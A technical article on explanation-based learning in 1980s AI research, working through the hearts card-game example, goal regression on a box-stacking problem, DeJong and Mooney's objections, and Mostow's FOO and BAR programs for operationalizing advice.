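# Explanation-Based Learning: Generalizing from One Example by Proof, and What It Implies for Learning Human Goals

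## Learning a rule from one example

Explanation-based learning (EBL) is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a general rule from a single example. The program uses what it already knows about the subject to explain why the example is an instance of the concept it is learning, and it keeps only the features that the explanation needed. Researchers in artificial intelligence built the main systems in the 1980s. One learned when a particular step helps in solving an integral, and another learned how a kidnapping for ransom works from a story a few lines long. The method depends heavily on the program's initial knowledge, and much of the later research concerns what to do when that knowledge is wrong, incomplete or too slow to use. The method is also relevant to how a machine might learn what a person wants from the reasons the person gives, because a reason, like an explanation,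 shows which features of a choice mattered.

### A hand of hearts

Ellman's (1987) survey, *Explanation-Based Learning*, introduces the idea with the card game hearts. Four players hold thirteen cards each and play thirteen tricks. In each trick, one player leads a card, the others must play the same suit if they have it, and the highest card of the suit led takes the trick. The player who takes a trick gets one point for each heart in it. In the simplest version, the aim is to finish with as few points as possible.

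A student is learning the game by looking over a teacher's shoulder. On the fourth trick, the leader plays the eight of hearts. The teacher holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts and six cards in other suits, and so has to play a heart. The teacher plays the seven.

The student can explain this choice from the rules of the game and some common sense. Whoever takes the trick collects points because it contains a heart, so it is best to lose it. High cards tend to take later tricks, so, other things being equal, it is better to get rid of a high card now than a low one. The seven is the highest heart in the teacher's hand that is certain to lose, because the eight already beats it. The queen would lose only if a later player played the king or the ace.

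The student drops the trick number, the scores (two points for Dick, none for anyone else), and the ranks of the teacher's six other cards, because the explanation would still hold if any of them changed. The explanation depends on the seven and the eight only because the seven is lower than the eight and the eight's suit puts a point in the trick. The student can therefore keep these relations and drop the particular cards, which gives Ellman's rule for any trick with a heart in it: "play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose the trick."

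The rule also covers a situation that looks quite different. In the sixth trick of a game, the ten of spades has been led and the queen of hearts has been played. The student has three points and holds the ace, eight and four of spades. The suit led is now spades, but the trick contains a heart, so the rule applies and the student plays the eight. The ace would take the trick, and the four would waste a chance to get rid of a higher card.

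The rule is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. The advice to shed high cards holds "all other things being equal", and a stronger player will know of hands where they are not. The rule also doesn't help a student who holds no card that is sure to lose.

### Learning from similarities

Most research on learning from examples at the time instead used similarity-based learning, also called empirical learning. In this approach, a program examines many examples of a concept and looks for what they have in common, with little or no prior knowledge of the subject. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, took the name from Michael Lebowitz and extended it to programs that also look for differences between examples and non-examples. They described generalizing as a search through a vast space of possible definitions, in which the examples rule definitions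 out.

The hearts hand shows why such a search needs many examples. Someone who saw the teacher play the seven without knowing the point of the game could explain it with either "play your third-lowest card in the leader's suit" or "play your second-highest card in the leader's suit". The trick with the spades eliminates the third-lowest rule, which would pick the ace, but not the second-highest rule, which picks the eight, as the correct rule does. A learner who relied on fit alone would need at least one more hand, such as the ace, king and four of spades under a ten, where the second-highest card is the king and takes the trick. The student who knew why the seven was right never had to consider "second-highest", because nothing in the rules of hearts gives a reason for it.

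Part of the appeal of EBL was that people seem to learn this way too. Ellman pointed to a textbook on logic circuits that shows a three-bit shift register and then has readers design a four-bit one as an exercise. In the 1987 version of his survey, he conceded that the EBL literature cited no experiment showing that people can learn from single examples. The journal version, published two years later, cited one by Ahn and colleagues.

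### Background knowledge as a bias

A program that learns from examples has to generalize beyond them, and the examples alone don't determine how. In a card game, rules that fit all the hands seen so far equally well can pick different cards for a new hand. To choose between these rules, the program needs what Mitchell in 1980 called bias, now usually inductive bias, which is any ground for choosing one generalization over another apart from its fit to the examples. Without bias, a program could not make any prediction about a case it had not seen.

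In similarity-based programs, the bias usually comes from the design. A programmer may restrict the vocabulary in which the program can state its rules, or make it prefer the most specific description that covers the examples. These choices can strongly affect what the program learns without anyone noticing. If the vocabulary has a term for a card's place in the hand but none for "certain to lose", the program can learn "second-highest" but never the correct rule, however many hands it sees.

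EBL replaces this kind of bias with knowledge. The program favours generalizations that it can derive from what it already knows about the subject, which Ellman called a "bias toward explainability". Since this knowledge usually consists of plain statements, people can inspect it. An expert at hearts can read "high cards tend to take later tricks" and judge whether it is true before the program has seen any hands. A restricted vocabulary contains no statements to judge, so the only way to check it is to run the program and compare the results with the examples. The statements are also separate from the learning procedure, so a programmer can correct one, or apply the procedure to another subject, without rebuilding the system.

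Mitchell and colleagues thought the main advantage of explanation-based learning was that it justifies its generalizations. A similarity-based program cannot provide a reason why its generalization should hold for the next case, whereas an explanation-based program can provide a derivation. But the derivation justifies the rule only relative to the program's knowledge, which somebody has to supply. They thought this knowledge was clearly available for a large number of learning problems, but their evidence was a handful of worked examples, and they listed imperfect knowledge among the open problems.

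The two approaches may be closer than this contrast makes them look. In the 1989 version of his survey, Ellman suggested that if researchers wrote out the usual biases of similarity-based programs as explicit statements, those statements might amount to the starting knowledge of an explanation-based program. The remaining difference would then be whether a program stores its assumptions as statements or builds them into its procedures. Only a few researchers had begun to try writing out these biases at the time.

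### Facts, rules and proof trees

To do what the student does, a program needs its knowledge in a form it can reason with. The early papers used a small part of formal logic. A *fact* is a statement about particular things, such as "the eight of hearts is on the table." An *if-then rule* gives a conclusion that follows whenever certain conditions hold. A *variable* is a letter that can stand for any object, provided it stands for the same object everywhere in the rule.

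DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, gave an example from a program that learns to recognize cups. In words, the rule is that if x is light, and y is a part of x, and y is a handle, then x is liftable:

IS(x, LIGHT) ∧ PART-OF(x, y) ∧ ISA(y, HANDLE) → LIFTABLE(x)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "then". Suppose the program also has the facts that an object is red, is light, and has a handle. Putting the object in place of x and its handle in place of y satisfies all three conditions, so the program can conclude that the object is liftable. This conclusion doesn't depend on the object's colour, because no condition involves it.

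The student's reasoning about losing the trick needs two rules of the same form. In the first, c and d are cards and s is a suit. The second gives the conditions under which a card cannot win.

SUIT(c, s) ∧ SUIT(d, s) → SAME-SUIT(c, d)

ON-TABLE(d) ∧ SAME-SUIT(c, d) ∧ HIGHER(d, c) → SURE-TO-LOSE(c)

From these rules and the facts of the fourth trick, a program can prove that the seven of hearts is sure to lose. Written out with the conclusion at the top and its support underneath, the proof has the shape of a tree:

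```
SURE-TO-LOSE(7♥)
├── ON-TABLE(8♥)
├── SAME-SUIT(7♥, 8♥)
│   ├── SUIT(7♥, hearts)
│   └── SUIT(8♥, hearts)
└── HIGHER(8♥, 7♥)
```

The facts that matter are the ones at the ends of this *proof tree*'s branches. The scores and the trick number don't appear in the tree. If we replace the seven, the eight and hearts with the variables c, d and s throughout, every step still follows, and the same tree also covers the eight of spades under the ten. Longer proofs take more care because some values have to stay as they are. Explanation-based generalization (EBG), the method of Mitchell and colleagues, replaces particulars with variables without breaking any step.

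Three terms from their paper recur throughout the field. The *domain theory* is the rules and facts about a subject that the learner has before it sees the example. The *goal concept* is the concept that the learner has to define in usable terms, here something like "the right card to play"; it does not mean something a person wants. An *explanation* is a proof, from the domain theory, that the example satisfies the goal concept. This is much stricter than the everyday sense, in which a plausible story is often enough.

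### Where the program came from

Several groups arrived at these ideas while working on other problems. DeJong and Mooney traced the roots to STRIPS, a planning program for robots. In 1972, before explanation-based learning was a field, STRIPS's designers, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, described how it could generalize a finished plan and store it as a "macro-operator", a single step that does the work of several. Mostow's 1981 program FOO turned advice into terms that a program could act on. Ellman traced FOO to an older proposal by John McCarthy for a program that could take advice.

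DeJong (1981), in *Generalizations Based on Explanations*, aimed for what he called "insight learning". His system read a story, worked out how its events caused one another, and used those causal links to decide which details a general version of the story had to keep. He contrasted this with earlier learning programs that began with little or no knowledge and that, in his judgement, had largely failed to meet researchers' expectations. DeJong (1982), in *Automatic Schema Acquisition in a Natural Language Environment*, wrote that the method could learn from one trial because it was not inductive.

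Silver and Mitchell independently developed their own versions at about the same time. Silver's program LP learned to solve equations by studying sequences of solution steps. It assumed that the purpose of each step was to make the next one possible. It listed the conditions the next step required, removed those that already held, and took the rest as the current step's purpose. In 2x + 3x = 10, for instance, dividing both sides by the coefficient of x requires x to occur only once. It occurs twice until the terms are collected, so the purpose of collecting them is to reduce x to a single occurrence. LP then used such purposes to choose steps in new equations.

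Mitchell came to explanation-based learning from similarity-based learning. His program LEX used many examples to learn when each step in symbolic integration was worth trying. Its successor LEX2, which he built with Utgoff, also analyzed single examples. In a 1983 lecture paper he argued that a learning program should have an explicit statement of what it is trying to learn, so that it can justify its generalizations instead of merely fitting them to data.

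Two papers in consecutive 1986 issues of *Machine Learning* gave the field its general form. Mitchell and colleagues proposed explanation-based generalization (EBG) as a single method that would work in any subject and unify the earlier programs, and they used the same name for the whole family. DeJong and Mooney replied that EBG often stayed too close to the details of its one example. They also objected to the name, because analyzing an explanation can narrow a rule that is too broad as well as widen one that is too specific, and they proposed "explanation-based learning" instead. Ellman's survey, a year later, used their term for the field and kept EBG for Mitchell's method.

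## Explanation as proof: the generalization method step by step

In the hearts hand, variables could replace the cards, but many proofs contain values that depend on one another or must stay fixed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore specified what the learner starts with and what it must produce, and gave a procedure that works backwards through the proof to find how far each value can change.

### Four inputs and one output

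The learner starts with a goal concept, a domain theory, a training example and an operationality criterion. The training example is one instance of the concept, described by its features. The criterion requires a definition to be *operational*, meaning that it uses only terms the learner can observe or act on directly. The initial definition of the goal concept is not operational.

The learner has to use these four inputs to produce a generalization of the example that passes the operationality test and is a *sufficient condition* for the goal concept. Anything that meets a sufficient condition falls under the concept, but other things may too. For example, being a teacup is sufficient for being a drinking vessel, but wine glasses are also drinking vessels.

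Without the operationality criterion, the learner could return the definition it started with and learn nothing. Mitchell and colleagues thought of a concept as something a particular agent uses for a particular task, so a correct definition is not enough if the agent cannot use it.

### A box on an end table

Their main worked example, adapted from Borgida and colleagues, is about when one object can safely go on top of another. The goal concept covers pairs of objects, x on top and y underneath:

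SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y) ↔ NOT(FRAGILE(y)) ∨ LIGHTER(x, y)

The sign ↔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". A stack is safe if the lower object is not fragile or if the upper object is the lighter of the two. This definition is crude, since a light object can still crack a glass top, and any rule the learner derives from it will have the same flaw.

The training example is a red box, OBJ1, on a blue end table, OBJ2. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, in unspecified units. The description also records who owns each object. The domain theory contains three rules and one fact:

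```
Volume rule:      VOLUME(p, v) ∧ DENSITY(p, d) → WEIGHT(p, v × d)
Comparison rule:  WEIGHT(p, w1) ∧ WEIGHT(q, w2) ∧ LESS(w1, w2) → LIGHTER(p, q)
Default rule:     ISA(p, ENDTABLE) → WEIGHT(p, 5)
Fact:             LESS(0.1, 5)
```

The default rule supplies a weight for an end table when its actual weight is unknown. In this problem, the operational terms are those that describe the example, such as volume, density and colour, and a few others that are easy to check, such as LESS. WEIGHT and LIGHTER are not operational, so the learner cannot stop at "the box is lighter than the table".

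EBG's first step is to build the explanation. The learner extends each branch of the proof until it ends in an operational statement:

```
SAFE-TO-STACK(OBJ1, OBJ2)
└── LIGHTER(OBJ1, OBJ2)
    ├── WEIGHT(OBJ1, 0.1)
    │   ├── VOLUME(OBJ1, 1)
    │   └── DENSITY(OBJ1, 0.1)
    ├── WEIGHT(OBJ2, 5)
    │   └── ISA(OBJ2, ENDTABLE)
    └── LESS(0.1, 5)
```

The colours and owners drop out because no branch of the tree uses them. The volume and density of the box matter, and so does the lower object being an end table. The tree doesn't show which other volumes and densities would have been safe.

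### Working backwards through the proof

The second step settles this by *goal regression*. Regressing a statement through a rule means finding the conditions under which the rule yields that statement. The learner starts with the goal concept in its general form, SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y), and regresses it through the rules of the proof one at a time. At each rule, it finds the substitutions that make the rule's conclusion and the current statement identical. It then replaces the statement with the rule's conditions and applies the substitutions throughout. The first rule is the half of the definition that the proof used, LIGHTER(p, q) → SAFE-TO-STACK(p, q).

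| Rule | Substitutions | Conditions after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the definition | x for p, y for q | LIGHTER(x, y) |
| Comparison rule | x for p, y for q | WEIGHT(x, w1) ∧ WEIGHT(y, w2) ∧ LESS(w1, w2) |
| Volume rule | x for p, v × d for w1 | VOLUME(x, v) ∧ DENSITY(x, d) ∧ WEIGHT(y, w2) ∧ LESS(v × d, w2) |
| Default rule | y for p, 5 for w2 | VOLUME(x, v) ∧ DENSITY(x, d) ∧ ISA(y, ENDTABLE) ∧ LESS(v × d, 5) |

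The substitutions do most of the work. The volume rule's conclusion, WEIGHT(p, v × d), matches WEIGHT(x, w1) only if v × d replaces w1. Since w1 also occurs in LESS(w1, w2), the product has to go there as well. The default rule puts 5 in place of w2 in the same way. LESS is already operational and no rule concludes it, so the comparison stays as a condition. The learner ends with this rule:

VOLUME(x, v) ∧ DENSITY(x, d) ∧ LESS(v × d, 5) ∧ ISA(y, ENDTABLE) → SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y)

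In words, an object is safe to stack on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. The box's volume of 1 and density of 0.1 no longer appear. The 5 and the end table remain because the default rule assigns a weight of 5 only to end tables.

A similarity-based program that prefers simple features would have to consider vast numbers of them before it reached a product of two measurements. One such feature, an example from Mitchell and colleagues, is whether the two objects' owners are of different sexes. EBG obtains the product directly from the proof, without considering the alternatives.

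Regression also works through actions. Mitchell and colleagues reworked an example from the integration program LEX2, where the goal concept is the class of integrals that the program can solve by first moving a constant outside the integral sign. The training example is ∫7x² dx. Once the 7 is outside, a second step turns ∫xʳ dx into xʳ⁺¹/(r + 1), which is legal for any r except −1. This leaves no integral sign. If the learner takes the condition "no integral sign is left" back through both steps, it finds that the method works for a constant times x to any power except −1. The exception comes from the condition on the second step, since nothing in the single example, whose exponent is 2, suggests it.

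### The rule on new stacks

Five new stacks test the rule. The ashtray comes from DeJong and Mooney, who supposed that the domain theory also gives ashtrays a default weight of 1.

| Upper object | Lower object | Lighter, by the domain theory? | Covered by the learned rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, volume 4, density 1 | End table | Yes, 4 < 5 | Yes |
| Cushion, volume 50, density 0.05 | End table | Yes, 2.5 < 5 | Yes |
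| Crate, volume 2, density 3 | End table | No, 6 > 5 | No |
| Box, volume 1, density 0.1 | Workbench, volume 10, density 2 | Yes, 0.1 < 20 | No |
| Ashtray, density unknown | End table | Yes, 1 < 5 | No |

The rule covers the cushion, even though the cushion is fifty times the size of the original box. It does not cover the crate, but the crate may still be safe, because the end table might not be fragile. The rule gives only a sufficient condition, so an object that fails it can still belong to the concept.

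The last two stacks are safe, and the domain theory is enough to prove it, but the learned rule does not apply to either. In one, the box from the training example sits on a workbench four times as heavy as the end table, and the rule does not apply only because a workbench is not an end table. In the other, the rule does not apply because the ashtray's density is unknown, although its weight is known.

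### Why variables alone are not enough

Several early programs, including Mitchell's own of 1983, relied on the assumption that one can generalize a proof by putting variables in place of its constants. The assumption fails for the box, where replacing each constant at the ends of the branches with its own variable gives this rule:

VOLUME(x, v) ∧ DENSITY(x, d) ∧ ISA(y, t) ∧ LESS(d, w) → SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y)

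The number 0.1 was both the density of the box and its weight, because the volume happened to be 1. The new rule therefore compares a density with w. Nothing connects w to the lower object, so any number larger than the density will do. The rule would allow an iron block of volume 100 and density 8 on a wine glass, because w can be 9. Keeping 5 and ENDTABLE as constants fixes only part of the problem. A box of volume 100 and density 3 weighs 300, but it would still count as safe on an end table because 3 is less than 5.

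The designers of STRIPS had met this difficulty in 1972. *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer* (Mooney and Bennett, 1986) describes two of the STRIPS robot plans. In the first, the robot goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and then uses a special push that works only from Room 2. Replacing Room 2 with a variable makes the plan too general, since the robot could end up in a room where the push is impossible. In the second, the robot goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and pushes a box back into Room 1. Replacing both mentions of Room 1 with the same variable makes the plan too specific, because the box then has to end up in the room where the robot started, even though the robot could push it into a third room.

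### Wider than the example, narrower than the concept

The learned rule generalizes the example because it covers many other stacks. It also specializes the goal concept because it covers fewer stacks than SAFE-TO-STACK does. There are several possible ways to prove that a stack is safe, and the learner kept only the one it used for its example.

Full goal regression, an older technique from planning, would keep them all. In the box problem, the weight of each object can come from the volume rule or the default rule, which gives four ways to prove that x is lighter than y:

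- x has a computed weight and y is an end table, which is the route in the example;
- both weights are computed, and x's product is smaller than y's;
- x is an end table, and y has a computed weight greater than 5;
- both are end tables, which would require 5 to be less than 5 and so never works.

A fifth route uses the other half of the definition and requires only that y is not fragile. Mitchell and colleagues used a reduced form of regression that follows only the rules and substitutions in the example's proof. They acknowledged that the result is usually narrower than the goal concept and suggested research on methods that could learn from several examples.

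### DeJong and Mooney's objections

DeJong and Mooney saw this narrowness as a fault in the method. It was one of six objections in their reply:

1. A learner should also be able to narrow a concept that is too broad. Their example was a cup with a suitcase handle. It is easy to lift, but the hand gets in the way of drinking, and an explanation of that failure would help the learner to correct its concept.
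2. Mitchell and colleagues did not specify how the learner gets its explanation. It might construct one unaided or work one out by watching someone else, and these call for different treatment.
3. EBG often generalizes too little.
4. A fixed operationality criterion is the wrong kind of input, because what a learner can readily use depends on its abilities and changes as it learns.
5. A learner should make use of its *schemata*, which are packages of knowledge about familiar sequences of actions, when it generalizes.
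6. A mechanism that can undo substitutions should replace the reduced form of goal regression.

They support the third objection partly with the ashtray. The learner already has the weights of the ashtray (1) and the end table (5), yet it cannot use the rule it has just learned, because that rule requires a weight calculated from volume and density. The learner happened to find one box's weight that way, but the calculation has nothing to do with why a light object is safe.

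They made a similar point with a story about a kidnapping. The kidnapper telephones the victim's father to demand a ransom, and the domain theory contains a rule that a person who receives such a call knows what the caller wants. EBG keeps this step, so the learned concept of kidnapping requires a telephone. A ransom note would also have worked, because the rest of the story depends only on what the father knows.

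They were right about the rules that EBG produces in these cases. It is less clear that regression is at fault. If WEIGHT were on the list of operational terms, the learner could stop after the comparison rule and keep a much broader rule:

WEIGHT(x, w1) ∧ WEIGHT(y, w2) ∧ LESS(w1, w2) → SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y)

This rule covers both the ashtray and the workbench, but the learner has to work out two weights every time it uses the rule. Zito-Wolf (1991), in a review of Steven Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, used this same problem to ask whether a learner should expand WEIGHT or leave it for later. He saw little evidence that expanding everything as far as possible is the best policy.

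The telephone is harder to remove. The learner could end the explanation at what the father knows, but a kidnapping schema also needs an action that informs him. DeJong and Mooney replaced the telephone call with a general COMMUNICATE action, which works only if the domain theory already contains such a term. Mitchell and colleagues had pointed out that how broad the learned rule is depends strongly on how general the domain theory's rules are.

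### One global substitution

DeJong and Mooney also found a gap in the regression procedure, which produces the conditions of the new rule but leaves the conclusion unchanged. Their example is a proof about a suicide that uses a general rule about one person killing another. The learner starts from KILL(x, y), and the proof makes x and y the same person. The resulting conditions mention only y, but the conclusion still mentions x, so the rule would imply that everyone kills y. The box example does not expose the problem because its upper and lower objects remain distinct. Mahadevan had described a remedy in 1985, which is to run the proof forwards again from the new conditions to obtain the right conclusion.

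Mooney and Bennett's own method, EGGS (Explanation Generalization using Global Substitution), avoids the second pass. The learner writes out the rules of the proof in their general form, with separate variables for each rule, and notes every point where the conclusion of one rule supplies a condition of another. At each point it *unifies* the conclusion with the condition, which means it finds the least restrictive substitution that makes them identical. It collects the substitutions in a single list and applies them all to the proof at the end.

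Mooney and Bennett included SAFE-TO-STACK among the problems that EGGS had handled. Suppose that the half of the definition uses the variables a and b, the comparison rule e and f, the volume rule g, and the default rule h. Three unifications are enough:

| Expressions to unify | Substitutions added to the list |
|---|---|
| LIGHTER(a, b) and LIGHTER(e, f) | a for e, b for f |
| WEIGHT(e, w1) and WEIGHT(g, v × d) | a for g, v × d for w1 |
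| WEIGHT(f, w2) and WEIGHT(h, 5) | b for h, 5 for w2 |

The second unification connects g to a because a has already replaced e. After all six substitutions, the branches end in VOLUME(a, v), DENSITY(a, d), LESS(v × d, 5) and ISA(b, ENDTABLE), and the conclusion is SAFE-TO-STACK(a, b). This is the same rule that regression produced, with different variable names. The values 1 and 0.1 never appear because the list leaves out matches between a rule and the facts of the example.

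Mooney and Bennett compared the number of operations in each method. For the box's proof, which has 3 points where rules meet and 11 statements in its rules, their formulas give 3 unifications and 14 applications of a substitution for EGGS, 6 and at least 22 for regression with the second pass, and 3 and 33 for a generalized version of the STRIPS method. They warned that these counts are only a rough guide, because some unifications are much harder than others. DeJong and Mooney had claimed only that their method was more elegant, not that it was faster, and they agreed that it gives the same conditions as corrected regression for the same proof.

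The learner can also build the list while it constructs the proof, instead of generalizing afterwards. Krawchuk and Witten (1988) built generalization into the inference engine, the part of a program that draws conclusions.

The main practical difference is that the learner can undo a unification. If it removes the volume and default rules from the finished proof and undoes their two unifications, it is left with the broad rule about weights that covers the ashtray and the workbench. DeJong and Mooney pruned proofs this way whenever the learner already had a more general way to establish a step than the one in the example.

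### The most general rule for a given proof

Minton reversed the procedure in PRODIGY, a program that solved planning problems and learned rules to guide its own search. Minton and Carbonell (1987), in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, called the method explanation-based specialization. The program starts with the goal concept and rewrites parts of it in the same way that the example's proof expanded them. For the box, it replaces SAFE-TO-STACK with LIGHTER, then LIGHTER with a comparison of weights, and so on until it reaches the same final rule. Zito-Wolf found this version easier to understand because the result is plainly a narrower form of the goal concept.

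Minton's book also contains a proof that the method gives the most general correct rule that keeps the structure of the example's proof. The box example shows why. The rule is correct because every rewriting replaces a statement with conditions that guarantee it. It is also as general as the proof allows. If the same rules, in the same arrangement, prove some other stack safe, the volume rule must give the weight of the upper object, so that object has a volume v and a density d. The default rule must give the weight of the lower object, so that object is an end table with a weight of 5. The comparison rule then requires v × d to be less than 5. These are exactly the learned conditions, so the rule already covers the new stack.

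This result limits any explanation-based learner that must be correct, but only for a given proof. *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* (1992) points out that an example may have many proofs, some of which lead to much more general conditions than others. If the learner also knows that the end table is not fragile, it can prove the original stack safe in a single step. It then learns that anything can be stacked on an object that is not fragile, whatever their weights. The paper argues that in practice EBL often retains irrelevant features of its examples because it generalizes whichever proof it has.

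Minton's result is therefore compatible with DeJong and Mooney's complaint. EBG finds the broadest rule for the whole proof it has, but a different proof, or the same proof cut off earlier, may give a broader one. Zito-Wolf regarded a program's basis for choosing among these proofs and cutoffs as a form of bias. The domain theory determines which generalizations are correct, but not which of them is most useful.

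### The same operation in logic programming

Computer scientists already had a technique that works in much the same way, called *partial evaluation*. It takes a program and some of its input and carries out in advance the steps that depend only on that input. For example, if a program computes xⁿ by repeated multiplication and n is always 3, a partial evaluator can reduce it to x × x × x.

The domain theory for the box is a *logic program*, a set of facts and if-then rules that a computer runs by searching for proofs. Partial evaluation of SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y) replaces each statement with the conditions of a rule that concludes it, as regression does. Van Harmelen and Bundy (1988) stated the equivalence in their title, *Explanation-Based Generalisation = Partial Evaluation*. Zito-Wolf credited them, along with Kedar-Cabelli and McCarty, with making the equivalence precise, and thought the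 field had underappreciated it.

The equivalence let researchers in explanation-based learning use results from logic programming, a field Zito-Wolf judged to be ahead on several problems, including negation and rules that refer to themselves. A condition such as NOT(FRAGILE(y)) may hold only because the program has no proof that y is fragile, so a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Minton's method leaves expressions inside NOT unexpanded, and Zito-Wolf noted that the book doesn't explain why.

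### What the example is for

Partial evaluation does not need an example. Applied to the box problem, it would produce all the ways to prove a stack safe, including the ones for the workbench and the non-fragile table. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that, in principle, EBG does not need an example either. Mostow's FOO had worked from general advice about the card game hearts without looking at any play.

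They kept the example because it steers the search. They considered a vision system that must recognize cups by shape. The goal concept defines a cup by its function, as something stable that a person can lift and that is open at the top. Without examples, the learner would have to work out every possible design for a cup. If the domain theory offered ten ways to achieve each of the three properties, there would be a thousand combinations, most of which nobody would ever make. An actual cup directs the learner to a design that exists. Someone could instead describe in advance the kinds of cup the system will meet, but Mitchell and colleagues thought this description might be hard to write.

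*Lazy Partial Evaluation* (1992) also treats the number of rules as the main drawback of working without examples, since partial evaluation can need vast amounts of memory. Its method combines partial evaluation with EBG. The learner works from examples, as in EBG, but also generalizes and stores its work on failed proofs. Together, the proofs it has explored are equivalent to the original definition, so they can replace it, whereas EBG keeps the original definition and adds its new rule.

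A learner that relies on examples learns only about the kinds of case it has met, so it may need several examples to cover a concept. Kedar-Cabelli proposed combining the explanations of those examples. In an illustration from Mitchell and colleagues, a person can grasp a ceramic mug because it has a handle and a styrofoam cup because it is conical. The learner can define a cup as something with a handle or a conical shape, or it can keep only what the two explanations share, that a person can grasp the object. The second definition covers more cups, but the vision system would still have to work out from an object's shape whether someone could grasp it.

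## Operational descriptions and the carrying out of advice

Whether "a person can grasp it" is a usable test depends on who applies it. Someone at the table can check by picking up the cup, but a vision system cannot. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from Jack Mostow, who in 1981 defined a procedure as operational relative to a given agent and task if the agent can apply the procedure to solve the task.

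Whether a description is operational can depend as much on the task as on the agent. A hearts player choosing a card cannot use the condition "the player on my left has no spades", because she cannot see the other hands. Once the game is over and the cards are face up, she can use it to work out where she went wrong.

EBG depends on this requirement for usable terms. The domain theory for the box problem already implies every rule that EBG could derive, so if correctness were the only requirement, "there would be nothing to learn", as Mitchell and colleagues put it.

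### Advice that a player cannot follow

Mostow studied the same problem in advice. *Operationalizing Heuristics* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979) described operationalization as turning "well-defined but non-effective expressions" into ones that a machine can execute. Using the card game hearts as their example, Mostow and Hayes-Roth planned a system that would take in a task description, advice on how to do the task and definitions of the terms in the advice. It would then make the advice executable, combine the pieces and act on them.

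"Avoid taking points" is well defined, since anyone can tell at the end of a trick whether a player has managed it. But she can't do it directly, because her only action in a trick is to play a card, and the winner must take any hearts played. A player told "Don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left" is free to lead any suit, but she doesn't know what the opponents hold. In Ellman's terms, the first piece of advice requires an action that is not available to the player, and the second requires data that are not available.

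Mostow's program FOO (First Operational Operationaliser) rewrites such advice step by step. It uses definitions of terms from the game, such as "trick" and "point cards", and transformation rules that are not specific to hearts. Each rule specifies how to rewrite an expression and when the rewrite is allowed. The simplest rule, called unfolding, replaces a term with its definition. Mostow tested his programs mainly on hearts, and also on music composition.

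A person first has to write the advice in FOO's notation, which resembles the programming language Lisp:

```
(avoid (take-points me) (trick))
```

*Example Learning System*, a page of lecture notes from Cardiff University, gives the main intermediate expressions. In words, they run as follows:

| Transformation | The advice after this step |
|---|---|
| Unfold "avoid" and "trick" | See to it that I take no points while each player plays a card and the winner takes the trick |
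| Split the trick into its two stages | See to it that I take no points while the winner takes the trick, since nobody takes points while the cards are being played |
| Unfold "take points" | See to it that I take no point card while the winner takes the cards played |
| Partial matching | Do not be the winner of a trick that has points |
| Several further steps | When following suit in a trick that could have points, play a low card |

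The partial matching step compares two events, "the winner takes card c1" and "I take card c2". They are the same event if I am the winner and c1 is c2, so FOO treats these as the conditions under which the player takes points. The result, "do not win a trick that has points", is clearer than the original advice but still not operational, because a player choosing a card usually doesn't know who will win or what the later players will add. Further steps remove both unknowns and end with the low-card rule in the last row of the table. The player can follow this rule because she can see which suit was led, judge whether points are still possible, and choose her own card.

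### How much the user had to choose

FOO carried out each transformation, but a person chose which one to apply next. Some derivations took more than a hundred steps, and different choices could lead to different procedures. One derivation from "avoid taking points" produced the low-card rule, and another produced a program that searches through possible plays. The user therefore supplied most of the judgement about how each derivation should proceed, in addition to translating the advice from English to Lisp.

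Mostow's next program, BAR, took over part of this work. It labels the terms of the game by what a player can do with them. A player can always tell which cards are worth points, so that concept is "evaluable", but she cannot generally tell whether an opponent has run out of a suit. Events can be labeled "controllable" and constraints "achievable". BAR also has general rules for combining the labels, such as "An evaluable constraint on a controllable variable is achievable". For example, a player controls which card she plays and can see whether it is low, so she can satisfy the constraint "my card is low".

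These labels let BAR find which parts of an expression block its use. It then applies means-ends analysis, which picks steps that reduce the difference between the current state and the desired one. Earlier planners often relied on a handwritten table that matched differences to steps. In *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (Mostow, 1983), BAR instead analyzes the transformations themselves to find sequences that might help, so a programmer can add a new transformation without changing the rest of the program. BAR also plans in a simplified version of the problem.

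BAR cut the number of alternatives by a factor of about a thousand compared with an earlier operationalizer, but the user still had to choose among the remaining plans. The reduction in alternatives also doesn't show whether the procedures BAR derived played hearts well.

### What the low-card rule leaves out

Ellman identified one way in which the final rule is narrower than "avoid taking points" and two in which it is approximate.

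The rule is narrower because it covers only a player who is following suit. This limitation matters little in the current trick, since a card from another suit cannot win it. But a player with no card of the suit led has an unusually good opportunity to get rid of a dangerous card, and the rule does not specify which card to discard.

The first approximation replaces "the trick has points" with "the trick could have points". FOO's rules count something as possible unless the player knows that it is false, which makes the resulting rule overcautious. Early in the game, when everyone probably still has spades, a spade trick is unlikely to contain hearts, so it is a good time to get rid of the ace. But because a heart is still possible, the rule recommends a low spade, and the player is left with an ace that may take a trick full of hearts later.

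The second approximation replaces "a card that will lose" with "a low card". Low cards usually lose, but not always. If the two of hearts is led, the four takes the trick when the remaining two players are one whose only heart is the three and one who has no hearts.

Information was also lost earlier, when a person encoded the advice. The expression (avoid (take-points me) (trick)) concerns only the current trick, whereas a player wants few points over the whole game. The teacher in Ellman's opening example, thinking of later tricks, preferred the seven to the four and the two, though a player who reads "low" as "lowest" would play the two. Because the encoded advice leaves out later tricks, no sequence of correct transformations could have recovered the teacher's preference.

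FOO's rule does apply more widely than the student's rule from that example, which helps only a player who has a card that is sure to lose. A card is guaranteed to lose mainly when someone has already played a higher one in the suit led. A player who acts early in a trick often cannot count on that, but she can always play a low card. Ellman concluded more generally that a program has to give up some generality and accuracy to make advice operational.

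He also suggested a way to choose which losses to accept. FOO and BAR don't use examples from games, but a modified version could start with an example of a card that avoids taking points and require the translated advice to predict it. The example would rule out many derivations, as it does in EBG, and might show which approximations are appropriate. In the teacher's hand, for instance, a translation that recommended the two would fail this test, and the user would know to look for a better one.

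### Degrees of operationality

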